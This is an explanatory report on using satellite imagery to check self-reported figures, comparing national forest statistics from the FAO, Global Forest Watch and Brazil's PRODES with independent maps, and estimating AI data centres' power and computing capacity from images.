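# Checking declared figures from orbit: forest statistics and AI computing facilities

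## What a satellite can check, and what it cannot see directly

Checking a declared figure from orbit means comparing a number that a government or company reports about itself with satellite images of the land or buildings concerned. Governments report how much forest they have and how much they lose, and companies report how large their data centres are and when they will open. Satellites can photograph both forests and data centres, and the images are now cheap enough for universities, charities and journalists to make the comparison themselves.

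A self-reported figure can be wrong even if nobody lied. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compiles its global Forest Resources Assessment (FRA), now published every five years, from reports by 236 countries and territories. According to Global Forest Watch (2025), the World Resources Institute's public platform for satellite forest data, many countries use their own definitions and methods despite the FAO's guidelines. Some update their forest data only every 10 to 20 years, and some relied on data more than 30 years old for the 2020 edition.

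Companies' announcements can be inaccurate for other reasons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists changed construction plans, unscheduled delays and deliberate obfuscation, and notes that an early announcement can also serve as publicity. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence to check such announcements against. The research group Epoch AI started a public database of the largest AI sites in November 2025 because, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the sites' true capacity and progress had "remained opaque".

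Any outside check has four parts. The declared figure is the number that the government or company reports. The observation is what the sensor recorded, which may be only the brightness of a patch of land in several colours on one morning. The conversion model is the formula, with its assumptions, that turns the observation into an estimate of the declared quantity. Reference data, such as field plots, permits, meter readings or carefully interpreted images, let analysts test whether the model works.

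Converting satellite images into a figure for forest loss can take only two steps. Software labels each pixel as changed or unchanged, and an analyst converts the labels into hectares. Estimating a data centre's computing speed takes more steps. An analyst counts the cooling units, then estimates electrical power from that count, the number of chips from the power, and computing speed from the chips. An error at any step carries into all the later ones.

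When testing a map, people most often skimp on the reference data. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) ask mapmakers to set aside at least 30 percent of a project's budget for testing the map, and they regard a map without such a test as "merely an untested hypothesis". Their protocol, *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, is endorsed by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites. The people who label the reference locations should not know what the map shows there, and their labels should be of higher quality than the map's. Tyukavina and colleagues also avoid the term "ground truth" because field surveys contain errors too.

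### Pixels, clouds and archives

A satellite image is a grid of pixels, and the area of ground each pixel covers limits what anyone can make out. Landsat, the American government's long-running satellite series, has pixels 30 metres on a side, about eleven to the hectare. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels as small as 10 metres on a side, nine of which fit inside one Landsat pixel. Companies such as Vantor and Airbus sell images with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres, and ten thousand of the 30-centimetre pixels fit inside one Landsat pixel.

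Satellite images with 30-metre pixels show a cleared field or a felled block of forest, but usually not a single missing tree. With 10-metre pixels, the outline of a large building is recognisable, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using Sentinel-2 images to date the clearing of land and the completion of roofs. Identifying substations, rows of generators and cooling towers takes pixels of about 50 centimetres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres or finer for counting the fans on each cooling unit. The fans on the cooling towers of one Google building in Omaha are 5.5 metres across, so a whole fan would fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel.

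Seeing that something is there takes less detail than knowing what it is. According to Pike's *Resolution Comparison* (1997), one-metre pixels are enough to recognise a vehicle but not to identify it, 50-centimetre pixels are marginal for identification, and 25-centimetre pixels are sufficient.

Satellites also have to pass overhead at the right time. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each return to the same place every 16 days, and their orbits are offset so that one of them passes every 8 days, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) dataset guide, *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager and Thermal Infrared Sensor Collection 2 Level-1* (2020). A pair of Sentinel-2 satellites covers all land every five days, according to USGS's *Sentinel-2*. The company Planet photographs nearly the whole globe every day at a resolution of 3 to 5 metres.

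A satellite pass does not always produce a usable picture, because ordinary optical sensors record reflected sunlight and cannot see through cloud. According to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, the five-day revisit is meant to provide a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa, or one clear view in three to six passes. Clear views are less frequent in very rainy regions. Even clear images need careful interpretation. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, advises analysts to ask about the time of day, the season and the camera's angle first, since shadows and snow change how a site looks, and a building's walls are visible only when the satellite views it at an angle.

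Thermal sensors record the heat from surfaces and could in principle help show whether a facility is running, but their pixels are coarser. Landsat 8's thermal instrument has a resolution of 100 metres, according to NASA, so one pixel covers a hectare and blends a hot roof with the car park beside it. The files have 30-metre pixels because software resamples the data, which adds no detail. In March 2026 the company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures of buildings and equipment at that scale, but presents this as a subject for future research.

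Checking a claim about the past depends on archived images. terrabyte's *Landsat satellite missions* dates the 30-metre record from August 1982, which is long enough to test decades of forest statistics. Coverage by sharper images is patchier, and civilian researchers had none with sub-metre pixels before about 2000. Tyukavina and colleagues note that often the only way to test a Landsat map from that earlier period is to have people interpret the same Landsat images by eye, more carefully than the software did.

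Price used to rule out most of this work. A single Landsat image cost between $400 and $4,000 until the US government made the whole archive free under a 2008 policy, according to USGS's *Fifteen years of Open Data Allows Advancements in Landsat Use and Research* (2023). Sentinel-2 images are also free, but commercial images still cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Analysts therefore often watch a site in free, coarse images until something changes, and only then buy a sharp one. Krawec calls this two-step method tipping and cueing.

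### Omission and commission error

Change detection compares images of one place taken on different dates. It can miss a real change (an omission error) or flag one that never happened (a commission error).

In a hypothetical district of 10,000 hectares, loggers cleared 100 hectares last year. A satellite map shows 110 hectares of clearing. Of those, 80 hectares match real clearings, and 30 are false alarms, perhaps shadows or a field that dried out. The map misses the other 20 hectares that the loggers cleared.

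- Omission error is the share of real change that the map misses: 20 / 100 = 20 percent.
- Commission error is the share of mapped change that is false: 30 / 110 = 27 percent.

This map is poor, although its usual summary numbers look good. It labels 9,950 of 10,000 hectares correctly, an overall accuracy of 99.5 percent, but a map showing no clearing would score 99 percent. Its total of 110 hectares cleared is close to the true 100 because the missed clearings and the false ones partly cancel. More than a quarter of the area it maps as cleared is untouched, which an inspector would discover by visiting the mapped clearings but not by comparing totals.

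For this reason, Tyukavina and colleagues advise against pixel counting, in which the analyst adds up the changed pixels and reports the total as an area. They recommend drawing a random sample of locations, using better evidence to determine what happened at each one, and estimating the area from that sample with a margin of error. They also warn against subtracting one year's forest map from another's. If each map mislabels 20 percent of its pixels as forest or non-forest, and the errors are independent, the two maps will disagree on 32 percent of the land even if nothing has changed.

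### AI data centres: chips, power and computation

An AI data centre is a building or group of neighbouring buildings filled with chips specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors or Google's TPUs. Developers use these chips to train models (adjusting their internal numbers using large amounts of data), run experiments and answer users' requests. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site by computing capacity at the end of November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips.

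A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 8-bit number format that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it.

A site's IT power is the power its chips and the servers around them use. Total power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. The ratio of total power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts in total, a ratio of 1.3. Engineers usually quote PUE as an average over a period, but estimating a site's maximum power requires the ratio at peak load. That ratio is somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

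The quantities fit together like this:

- Total facility power = IT power × PUE
- Computing speed = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
- Training compute = computing speed × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

Power alone does not determine a site's computing speed, because some chips do more arithmetic per watt than others. Amazon's site at New Carlisle has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and Oracle's at Abilene has 824, yet Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has about a fifth less computing capacity. An analyst who knew the exact power of both sites but assumed they used the same chips would wrongly rank New Carlisle above Abilene.

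Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, and regulators have begun to use it as a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU AI Act, which places extra requirements on the providers of certain models, including those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass that threshold in about 35 hours and reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days.

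What belongs in the total is open to dispute. When legislators drafted the EU act, pre-training (the long first stage, on a large body of general data) made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later training in reasoning, for generating artificial training data, and for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The rules often leave this work out, so two companies could do the same work and honestly declare different totals.

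IT power and computing speed describe a site's capacity, whereas training compute describes how that capacity was used, and the two can differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that its sites consume on average 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance, and that share covers every kind of work the chips do, not just training. An analyst can count the fans on a roof but cannot see how fast they turn or who is using the chips inside. Cloud companies rent their chips to AI developers under contracts that are often secret.

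Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity, but concedes that they cannot show the chips or what the chips are computing. Forest felling is easier to check because a felled hectare usually stays visible for months, whereas a training run leaves no mark on the outside of the building.

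### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose a government declares that it lost 100,000 hectares of forest, and a satellite map shows a loss of 150,000 over the same period. The government and the mapmaker may have counted different things. Under the FAO's definition, deforestation is a lasting change of land use, so a logged area that foresters will leave to regrow is still forest. A satellite map of tree cover loss counts that area as loss. No sensor can determine whether a cleared area has been deforested or only logged, because that depends on what people intend to do with the land. Tyukavina and colleagues write that land use "cannot be sensed directly".

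The map may also be wrong because its commission errors outweigh its omissions, which a reference sample would reveal. The government's data may be out of date because officials extended an old trend into years that nobody surveyed, in which case the date of the last inventory matters more than any image. Officials may also have falsified the number. To establish that, an investigator has to rule out the innocent explanations and then find other evidence, such as internal records or a pattern of errors that always favours the person reporting.

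Data centres raise the same difficulty. If a company declares 300 megawatts and an outside analyst estimates 200, the company may mean total power where the analyst means IT power. The analyst may have mistaken one type of cooling unit for another. The image may date from before the last units arrived, or the company may have exaggerated. Any of the four could produce the gap, and nobody could tell from the image alone which one did.

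## Global Forest Watch and the forest figures countries report

The two best-known sources on the world's forests, the FAO and Global Forest Watch (GFW), can both be right even when their figures seem to contradict each other, because they use different evidence and count different things. In 2025 the FAO's new Forest Resources Assessment (FRA) reported that deforestation had slowed to 10.9 million hectares a year, while GFW reported that the tropics had lost a record 6.7 million hectares of primary rainforest in 2024, nearly twice the loss of 2023. Similarly, in 2015 the FRA put the world's net forest loss at 3.3 million hectares a year, while GFW's data showed a gross loss of 19.8 million.

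### How the University of Maryland maps tree cover loss

GFW takes its annual loss figures from a map that the University of Maryland updates every year. *High-Resolution Global Maps of 21st-Century Forest Cover Change* (Hansen, Potapov and colleagues, 2013) presented the first version, for 2000 to 2012. That version covers all land except Antarctica and some Arctic islands, a total of 143 billion Landsat pixels. Hansen and colleagues counted any vegetation taller than 5 metres as trees. They counted a pixel as lost only if its whole stand of trees was dead or gone, so the map does not show logging that takes only a few trees from a stand.

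They made the map in five steps:

1. The team collected 654,178 Landsat 7 images from growing seasons, when trees are in leaf. Software converted the raw readings to reflectance (the share of sunlight that the ground reflects), screened out cloud, shadow and water, and adjusted the images to match one another.
2. Few images are clear everywhere, so the software gathered all the clear views of each pixel and summarised them. For each colour band it calculated the lowest, highest and middle values, several averages, and the slope of reflectance over time.
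3. Analysts studied satellite images by eye, including some sharp enough to show tree crowns, and marked examples of tree cover, loss, gain and no change.
4. A program used these examples to classify every pixel. It relied on decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on a pixel's statistics, such as whether its lowest red reflectance falls under a certain value. The team trained several decision trees on different samples of the examples and combined the results.
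5. To date each loss, further rules picked out the year with the steepest fall in estimated tree cover and in a greenness index calculated from red and near-infrared light.

The map records gain more crudely, giving one total for the twelve years and leaving out regrowing forest that already had trees in 2000.

Hansen and colleagues found that tree cover disappeared from 2.3 million square kilometres (230 million hectares) between 2000 and 2012 and appeared on 0.8 million. About 0.2 million square kilometres lost tree cover and then regained it, a pattern typical of plantations that foresters cut and replant.

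To test the map, the team drew a random sample of 1,500 blocks, each 120 metres across, and interpreted them by eye. Worldwide, 13 percent of the loss on the map was false, and the map missed 12 percent of the actual loss. In the tropics it missed 17 percent. The map was less accurate for gain, missing 26 percent worldwide and 52 percent in the tropics, although the tropical figure has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Overall accuracy for loss was 99.6 percent, but a map showing no loss anywhere would have scored 98.3 percent.

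The sample also gave an independent estimate of the total loss, which was 2.2 million square kilometres with a standard error of 0.3 million. This agrees well with the map's 2.3 million, but the estimate's 95 percent interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.8 million. The 1,500 blocks cover the whole world and are far too few to yield an error rate for Malaysia or Nigeria, so testing one country's figure requires a new reference sample from that country.

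The map is less reliable about when forest was lost than about whether it was lost. Interpreters could date the loss from a second satellite sensor in only 56 percent of the blocks. In those cases, the map had the right year 75 percent of the time and was within one year 97 percent of the time. Comparisons over five or ten years are therefore more reliable than comparisons of single years, provided the map's sensitivity stays the same throughout, but that sensitivity later changed.

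### How countries' figures reach the FAO

The FAO relies on governments for the FRA's figures rather than measuring forests itself. Governments in 197 countries and areas nominate national correspondents, who fill in 22 tables online. For the 2025 edition, the tables covered 1990 to 2025. According to the FAO, correspondents must cite their original data and describe how they estimated, forecast or reclassified anything. About 30 experts then review the reports for completeness, correct definitions and consistency, sometimes comparing them with other published figures. The country's head of forestry can object before publication. FAO staff prepared 42 desk studies for places that sent no report, which together hold 1.6 percent of the world's forest. They also filled in some missing years so that the global trends could include more countries.

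Countries base their figures on very different kinds of evidence. Some conduct a national forest inventory, in which field teams measure trees on sample plots across the country. This is expensive and takes years. Others rely on satellite maps, government registers, academic studies or an expert's judgment. Correspondents then have to project the last measurement forward to the year the FAO asks about. Reporting for the 2025 edition began in February 2023, so the 2025 figures had to be based at least partly on forecasts.

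Suppose a country's inventories recorded 10 million hectares of forest in 2005 and 9.5 million in 2015, a loss of 50,000 hectares a year. A correspondent who assumes that rate continued will report 9 million hectares for 2025. If clearing doubled after 2015, the true figure is 8.5 million. The correspondent has followed the rules, but the error will remain until the next inventory.

Many countries report such stale figures, but those countries hold little of the world's forest. Nesha, Herold and colleagues (2021) graded the evidence behind the 2020 edition in *An assessment of data sources, data quality and changes*. Only 125 of 236 countries and territories based their forest area on good data from 2013 or later, but those 125 held 93 percent of the world's forest. Trends need at least two comparable measurements, and only 103 countries and territories, with 86 percent of the forest, had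 good data for them. The weakest trend data came mostly from Africa. The evidence had improved rapidly, however, as the number of countries with a good inventory of their own rose from 48 in the 2005 edition to 102 in the 2020 edition.

Four of the nine people who wrote that assessment worked at the FAO. The grades measure only the age and type of the data, so a recent satellite map gets the top grade whether its error is 5 percent or 30 percent.

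UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025) gives the main results of the 2025 edition of the FAO report. Forest covers 4.14 billion hectares, about a third of all land. Between 2015 and 2025, the world lost 10.9 million hectares a year to deforestation and gained 6.78 million of new forest, a net loss of 4.12 million a year. In the 1990s, deforestation was 17.6 million hectares a year and net loss was 10.7 million.

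The same edition of the FRA that shows a long decline in net forest loss also shows a recent increase, which the ten-year average hides. Our World in Data, which charts the FRA's figures, puts net loss at around 5 million hectares a year for 2020 to 2025. If the average for the whole decade was 4.12 million, net loss in the first half must have been a little over 3 million a year.

### Why the two sources give different totals

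The FAO counts land as forest if it covers more than half a hectare, has trees taller than 5 metres and has a canopy over more than 10 percent of the ground. It also counts land where young trees will reach those thresholds. It excludes land whose main use is agricultural or urban, regardless of how many trees grow there, so an oil palm plantation or a city park is not forest. The Maryland map records only whether tall vegetation is present, so GFW counts oil palms as tree cover. GFW also counts logged land as a loss even if the trees will regrow, while the FAO still counts that land as forest.

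The choice of canopy threshold matters nearly as much. In Hansen and colleagues' data, land with more than 25 percent tree cover in 2000 totals 4.1 billion hectares, while land with more than 50 percent totals 3.3 billion. Raising the threshold from 25 to 50 percent also cuts the counted loss between 2000 and 2012 from 211 million hectares to 183 million. GFW users can set the threshold themselves, so two people can quote different totals from the same map.

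Gross loss is all the forest that disappeared, and net loss is gross loss minus new growth. Many governments send the FAO only their total forest area for each year, which is enough to calculate the net change but not the gross loss.

A hypothetical country shows how much these choices can make the figures differ. In one year, its satellite map records 100,000 hectares of tree cover loss. Of these, 40,000 are timber plantations that companies harvested and will replant, 25,000 are forest that burned and will regrow, and 35,000 became farms and roads. Elsewhere in the country, 30,000 hectares of abandoned farmland became new forest.

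| Figure | Calculation | Hectares |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cover loss | as mapped | 100,000 |
| Deforestation | 100,000 − 40,000 − 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Net forest loss | 35,000 − 30,000 | 5,000 |

One newspaper could report a loss of 100,000 hectares and another a loss of 5,000, and both would be correct. The net figure, 5,000, is by far the easiest to distort. If officials overstate the new forest by 5,000 hectares, an error of one sixth, the country will report no net loss.

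The conflicting headlines of 2025 also reported different quantities. The FAO's 10.9 million hectares is a ten-year average for all kinds of forest, and it excludes land where the trees will return. GFW's 6.7 million hectares is a single year's loss of tropical primary forest, including forest that burned and may recover. An extra 3 million hectares in one bad year raises a ten-year average by only 0.3 million. Because the correspondents started work in 2023, many of their reports probably contained no measurements from 2024. The World Resources Institute's *Global Forest Review* reports that tropical rainforest loss slowed in 2025, so the record year did not begin a steady rise.

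GFW offers a "deforestation proxy" meant to be closer to the FAO's definition. A separate dataset assigns each area of loss to its most likely main cause, and the proxy counts only losses from commodity farming, the growth of towns and shifting agriculture that advances into primary forest. In the invented country, the proxy would give 35,000 hectares if the dataset assigned every cause correctly. If the dataset wrongly assigned a tenth of the plantation harvest to commodity farming, the proxy would give 39,000, about 11 percent too much. The proxy relies on another conversion model, whose errors add to the map's.

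Each source has critics. Critics of the FRA object to old data, inconsistent methods and national reports that outsiders cannot reproduce. They also object to net figures, because a new plantation can cancel out the loss of an ancient forest that held far more carbon and wildlife. The FAO cannot update old inventories, but it has addressed some of the other complaints. It now reports deforestation and new forest separately where countries supply the data, and it publishes all 236 country and area reports.

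Critics of GFW reply that grouping a replanted timber crop with a permanent clearing makes forest loss look worse than it is. GFW answers that users can filter the data by cause, canopy or forest type. Hansen and colleagues go further and argue that a definition based on land use hides whether trees are there. They point out that Canada and Indonesia both cleared natural forest without turning it into farmland, yet Indonesia reported losing more than 500,000 hectares a year and Canada reported no change. Their objection is partly fair, but anyone checking whether a government's declared deforestation is true has to use the definition that government used.

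### Forest extent in Malaysia and Nigeria

A country's forest area is simpler to compare than its forest loss because it involves only one date. *Comparing Forest Extent in 2020* (Carter, Goldman and Hooijmans, 2024) sets Maryland's tree cover figures beside those of the 2020 FRA. Maryland's global total was 4,018 million hectares and the FRA's was 4,059 million, a difference of 1 percent.

Malaysia's figures are much further apart. The satellite map shows 28.6 million hectares of tree cover, about 50% more than the 19.1 million hectares of forest the government reported. The most likely explanation is that the map counts oil palm, which grows well above 5 metres and covers large parts of the country, while the government's forest figure excludes it. Carter and colleagues found that leaving out oil palm plantations brought the satellite figure considerably closer to the government's.

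Other countries report more forest than the map shows. Australia's reported forest is 52 percent larger than its mapped tree cover, perhaps because the government counts vegetation 2 metres or taller. Canada and the Nordic countries also report more, since their figures include logged land that has yet to regrow. The differences in both directions largely cancel out in the global total, so the 1 percent agreement is little evidence that any single country's figures match.

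Nigeria is a more encouraging case for the method. In the 2015 FRA, its government's figure for forest area in 2000 was 46 percent below the satellite figure. By the 2020 edition, the government had used better data to revise its figure for 2000, and the gap shrank to 3 percent. The comparison had exposed a real weakness in the official figure without anyone needing to suspect Nigeria of lying. The later agreement proves less if Nigeria's officials also used Landsat, because both figures could then contain the same errors.

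### Earlier tests of the FRA

Alan Grainger, a geographer at the University of Leeds, questioned the FRA's trends before the Maryland map existed. In *Difficulties in tracking the long-term global trend in tropical forest area* (2008), he compared four FAO assessments. Each one showed tropical forest declining, but he could find no clear trend across them because every new edition had revised the old figures. According to an archived news report, News Sniffer's *'No clear trend' in forest loss*, the FAO first put natural tropical forest in 1980 at 1,970 million hectares and later at 1,910 million. The FAO replied that it had obtained better data and that the assessments had used different criteria. Grainger said that the FAO had made each study more consistent internally but had made the studies less consistent with one another.

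Grainger then assembled a second series, for tropical moist forest only, from a range of sources. Mongabay's *Research finds no convincing evidence for decline in tropical forests* (2008) reports that the series starts at 1,081 million hectares in 1980 and ends at 1,181 million in 2000, for the same 63 countries. By these figures, the forest grew by 100 million hectares during two decades of heavy clearing.

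Grainger did not deny that people were cutting down tropical forest. He suggested that errors might be hiding a decline, or that regrowth in some places was offsetting clearing elsewhere. In Miller-McCune's interview *Seeing the Rainforest for the Trees*, he also agreed that some of the rise came from more accurate satellite surveys, which gave slightly higher totals than earlier expert estimates. A trend means little when the method changes between its first point and its last, so his figures are poor evidence that the forest was stable. The FAO now tells readers not to compare one edition of the FRA with another.

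The FAO's satellite survey is a better test, because the surveyors applied the same land-use definition as the FRA. *Global forest land-use change 1990–2005* (Lindquist, D'Annunzio and colleagues, 2012) describes the survey, which the FAO carried out with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The surveyors used Landsat images from 1990, 2000 and 2005 to examine squares 10 kilometres on a side at points where whole degrees of latitude and longitude cross, with fewer points in the far north. They processed 15,779 squares and kept 13,066, about 1 percent of the world's land, after removing those with missing data or extreme values and those that national reviewers had changed or rejected.

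Software first sorted the land in each square by what covered it. More than 200 experts from 102 countries then corrected the labels and identified how people were using the land, according to the FAO. They added local knowledge that a satellite image lacks, but they also made the survey less independent, since many of them worked on forests for the countries whose reports the survey was meant to check.

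The first results, published in 2011, put the world's forest in 2005 at 3.69 billion hectares, 9 percent less than the 4.06 billion in the 2010 FRA. They put net loss between 1990 and 2005 at 72.9 million hectares, about a third less than the 107.4 million that countries had reported. Mongabay's *Global forest cover lower than previously estimated says UN* (2011) attributes much of the difference in net loss to outdated reports from Africa.

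The two sources also differed on the trend in net forest loss, which slowed after 2000 in countries' reports but sped up in the satellite survey, from 4.1 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 6.4 million between 2000 and 2005. For anyone judging whether conservation policy was working, this discrepancy was more serious than the 9 percent one. Out-of-date inventories could explain it, but a difference in definitions could not.

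The satellite survey also had weaknesses. It performed poorly where the canopy covers less than 30 percent of the ground, so some of the 370 million hectares missing from its total may be dry, open forest that it failed to detect. The final report in 2012 raised the 2005 total from 3.69 to 3.8 billion hectares, and a later update, which the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) summarised, gave 3.89 billion for 2010. Grainger's complaint about the FRA applies to this survey too, because its totals, read as a series, show forest expanding by 200 million hectares, although the survey itself had found a net loss.

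### How far satellite maps agree with one another

Global forest maps differ from one another, so a mismatch between one map and a government's figures is weaker evidence that the figures are wrong. Castle, Newton and colleagues (2026) overlaid eight widely used global maps in *Global forest dataset incongruence creates high uncertainties*. At least one map showed forest on 6.8 billion hectares, but all eight agreed on only 26 percent of that area. Agreement was 50 percent in moist tropical forest and 12 percent in dry tropical forest, where trees are scattered and the result depends most on how forest is defined.

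Castle and colleagues then tried to remove the obvious causes of disagreement. Converting every map to 500-metre pixels raised agreement only from 26 to 27 percent. Definitions made a bigger difference, and agreement rose to 47 percent when the researchers also restricted the comparison to the six maps that count sparse forest. Joseph Sexton, who had led an earlier comparison of eight maps, told NASA that the disagreement was "not the technology's fault" and came mainly from definitions. The newer results support that only in part, since maps with broadly similar definitions still disagreed on more than half of the area. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences in training examples, software and sensor types, and from differences in date, because no single year suited all eight maps.

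Agreement among all eight maps is a strict test, however, because it fails if even one map differs. If eight maps of the same forest each independently missed a random tenth of it, each would correctly map 90 percent of the forest, but all eight would agree on only 43 percent (0.9 to the eighth power). The study measured agreement and did not test which maps were accurate, so the 26 percent figure does not show how often any particular map is wrong.

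A smaller comparison in the same study is more relevant to checking declared losses. Castle and colleagues compared the Maryland map with a European map of change in tropical moist forest, in the part of Brazil where the white-cheeked spider monkey lives. Both maps showed deforestation in only 37 percent of the area that either showed as deforested between 2016 and 2021. For 2021 alone, the overlap was nearly 50 percent.

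Part of the mismatch comes from how the maps record change. The Maryland map records only the first loss in each pixel, while the European map can move a pixel back and forth between forest, degraded forest and cleared land. But the two maps disagree here even though this is dense tropical forest, where maps agree best. An official who wanted to dismiss an inconvenient satellite figure could point to the other map.

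### What the comparison can test in one country

Hansen and colleagues compared their map with countries' own figures, region by region. They used r², which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation between countries in one set of figures is explained by a linear relationship with the other set. They left out the country with the most forest in each region so that it would not dominate the result. The table gives r² for mapped net change against the net change that countries reported to the FRA, and for mapped gross loss against the amount of wood they reported harvesting.

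| Region | Forest area: reported and mapped net change (r²) | Wood: reported harvest and mapped gross loss (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, without Brazil | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Africa, without the Democratic Republic of Congo | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Southeast Asia, without Indonesia | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Europe, without Russia | 0.02 | 0.68 |

In Latin America, most forest loss is permanent clearing for farms, so the FAO's definition of loss and the map's apply to nearly the same land, and the figures match fairly well. Several governments there also used satellite data in their official reports, so the two sets of figures are less independent than they appear. The match is poor in Africa because forest inventories are scarce and thinly wooded land is difficult to map.

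Europe's match was only 0.02 because net change was close to zero in both sources, which left little variation to compare. The low figure is not evidence that European governments misreport their forests. When Hansen and colleagues compared the map with the wood harvest instead, the match rose to 0.68, because felling is what the map detects in Europe. An analyst can therefore learn a good deal from the map about Europe's declared wood harvest, but almost nothing about its declared net change.

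Declared gains are harder to check than declared losses. Hansen and colleagues could not readily find the large increases in forest that China, and to a lesser extent India, had reported. The countries may have exaggerated, but the difference could also come from definitions. The FAO counts a plantation as forest from the day of planting, while a seedling takes years to reach the 5 metres at which the satellite map counts it as a tree. The FAO's survey, in which experts judged the land use, found a net gain in Asia of 1.4 million hectares a year between 1990 and 2005, partly because of planting in China. The satellite record alone cannot show which reports are true, so someone has to visit the plantations or wait to see whether the trees grow.

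For a single country, the comparison works best on gross loss over several years in dense forest. The analyst has to apply the government's thresholds, remove tree crops, separate temporary losses from permanent ones and draw a reference sample inside the country. If the remaining gap is larger than the sampling error, Nigeria's revision suggests that the analyst should check the date of the last inventory before suspecting falsification.

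Even a careful comparison tests only totals, because the FRA gives one figure for each country and does not show where the forest was lost. Checking a government's claim place by place requires the government to publish its own map. In 2013, Hansen and colleagues knew of only one country, Brazil, that produced and shared such maps every year.

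## Brazil and Indonesia: official satellite monitoring compared with independent maps

Brazil and Indonesia both measure deforestation from satellite images, so outsiders can compare their official figures with an independent map based on the same kind of evidence. This comparison doesn't rely on the old inventories and forecasts behind many of the FAO's figures. Definitions, reporting periods and methods still differ, but analysts can remove some of those differences by filtering the data.

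The comparison was already useful when the Maryland map first appeared in 2013. Hansen and colleagues confirmed the decline that Brazil had reported. Their map showed the country's annual forest loss falling from over 40,000 square kilometres in 2003–2004 to under 20,000 in 2010–2011. Indonesia's loss rose from under 10,000 square kilometres a year in 2000–2003 to over 20,000 in 2011–2012, even though its government had stopped licensing new concessions in primary forest in 2011. (A square kilometre is 100 hectares.)

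### How Brazil's PRODES system works

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) runs PRODES, which has produced an annual deforestation rate for the Legal Amazon, a region of nine states, since 1988. The PRODES year runs from August to July. Interpreters mark clearings by eye, whereas the Maryland map relies on software. According to *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2025 é de 5.796 km2* (2025), INPE now records clearings larger than 1 hectare but counts only those above 6.25 hectares in the annual rate, so that new rates remain comparable with old ones. A clearing of 6.25 hectares covers about 69 Landsat pixels, while the Maryland map can show the loss of a single pixel.

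Cloud used to hide much of the region. Between 2000 and 2024, INPE failed to observe an average of 266,000 square kilometres a year, an area about the size of New Zealand. It now combines Sentinel-2 images with radar, which works through cloud, and it observed all the areas it analysed for the 2025 estimate. The images are also taken closer together in time. From 2008 to 2024, each year's images spanned 170 days on average, but those for 2025 spanned only 48.

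INPE first publishes an estimate of each rate, based on the areas where it expects nearly all the clearing, and then a final figure for the whole region the next year. For 2024, the estimate showed a fall of 31 percent, while INPE's *Nota técnica PRODES 2024 consolidada* (2025) gives a final fall of 28 percent, from 9,064 to 6,518 square kilometres.

PRODES counts some forest destroyed by fire, although outsiders often describe it as excluding fire, as WRI's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* does. INPE leaves out forest that a fire has damaged, but it counts forest that has lost its whole canopy after progressive degradation. The Brazilian government's *Dinâmica atual do desmatamento* (2025) gives fires that completely destroy the tree structure as an example. Complete canopy loss after progressive degradation made up 7 percent of INPE's total in 2022, 27 percent in 2024 and 38 percent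 in 2025.

### Why the two Amazon figures for 2025 differ

PRODES put deforestation at 5,796 square kilometres for the year to July 2025, 11 percent less than the year before. Global Forest Watch (2026) gives the PRODES fall as 12 percent and compares it with Maryland's figure for primary forest loss without fire, which fell 41 percent in calendar 2025, more than three times as much.

Patch size does not explain the gap. When Global Forest Watch counted only patches of at least 6.25 hectares, the University of Maryland's figure for non-fire loss still fell 39 percent. INPE's use of an early estimate for 2025 does not explain the gap either. In October 2026 INPE announced a further fall of 41.8 percent, to 3,335 square kilometres, which implies a revised 2025 figure of about 5,730 square kilometres, only 1 percent below the estimate.

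Fire explains much more of the difference. Global Forest Watch removed fire from the Maryland data, assuming that PRODES excludes it, but fire had destroyed over a third of the forest counted in the PRODES total for 2025. Without fire, the PRODES totals are about 4,760 square kilometres for 2024 and 3,590 for 2025, a fall of about 24 percent, which is twice the published rate.

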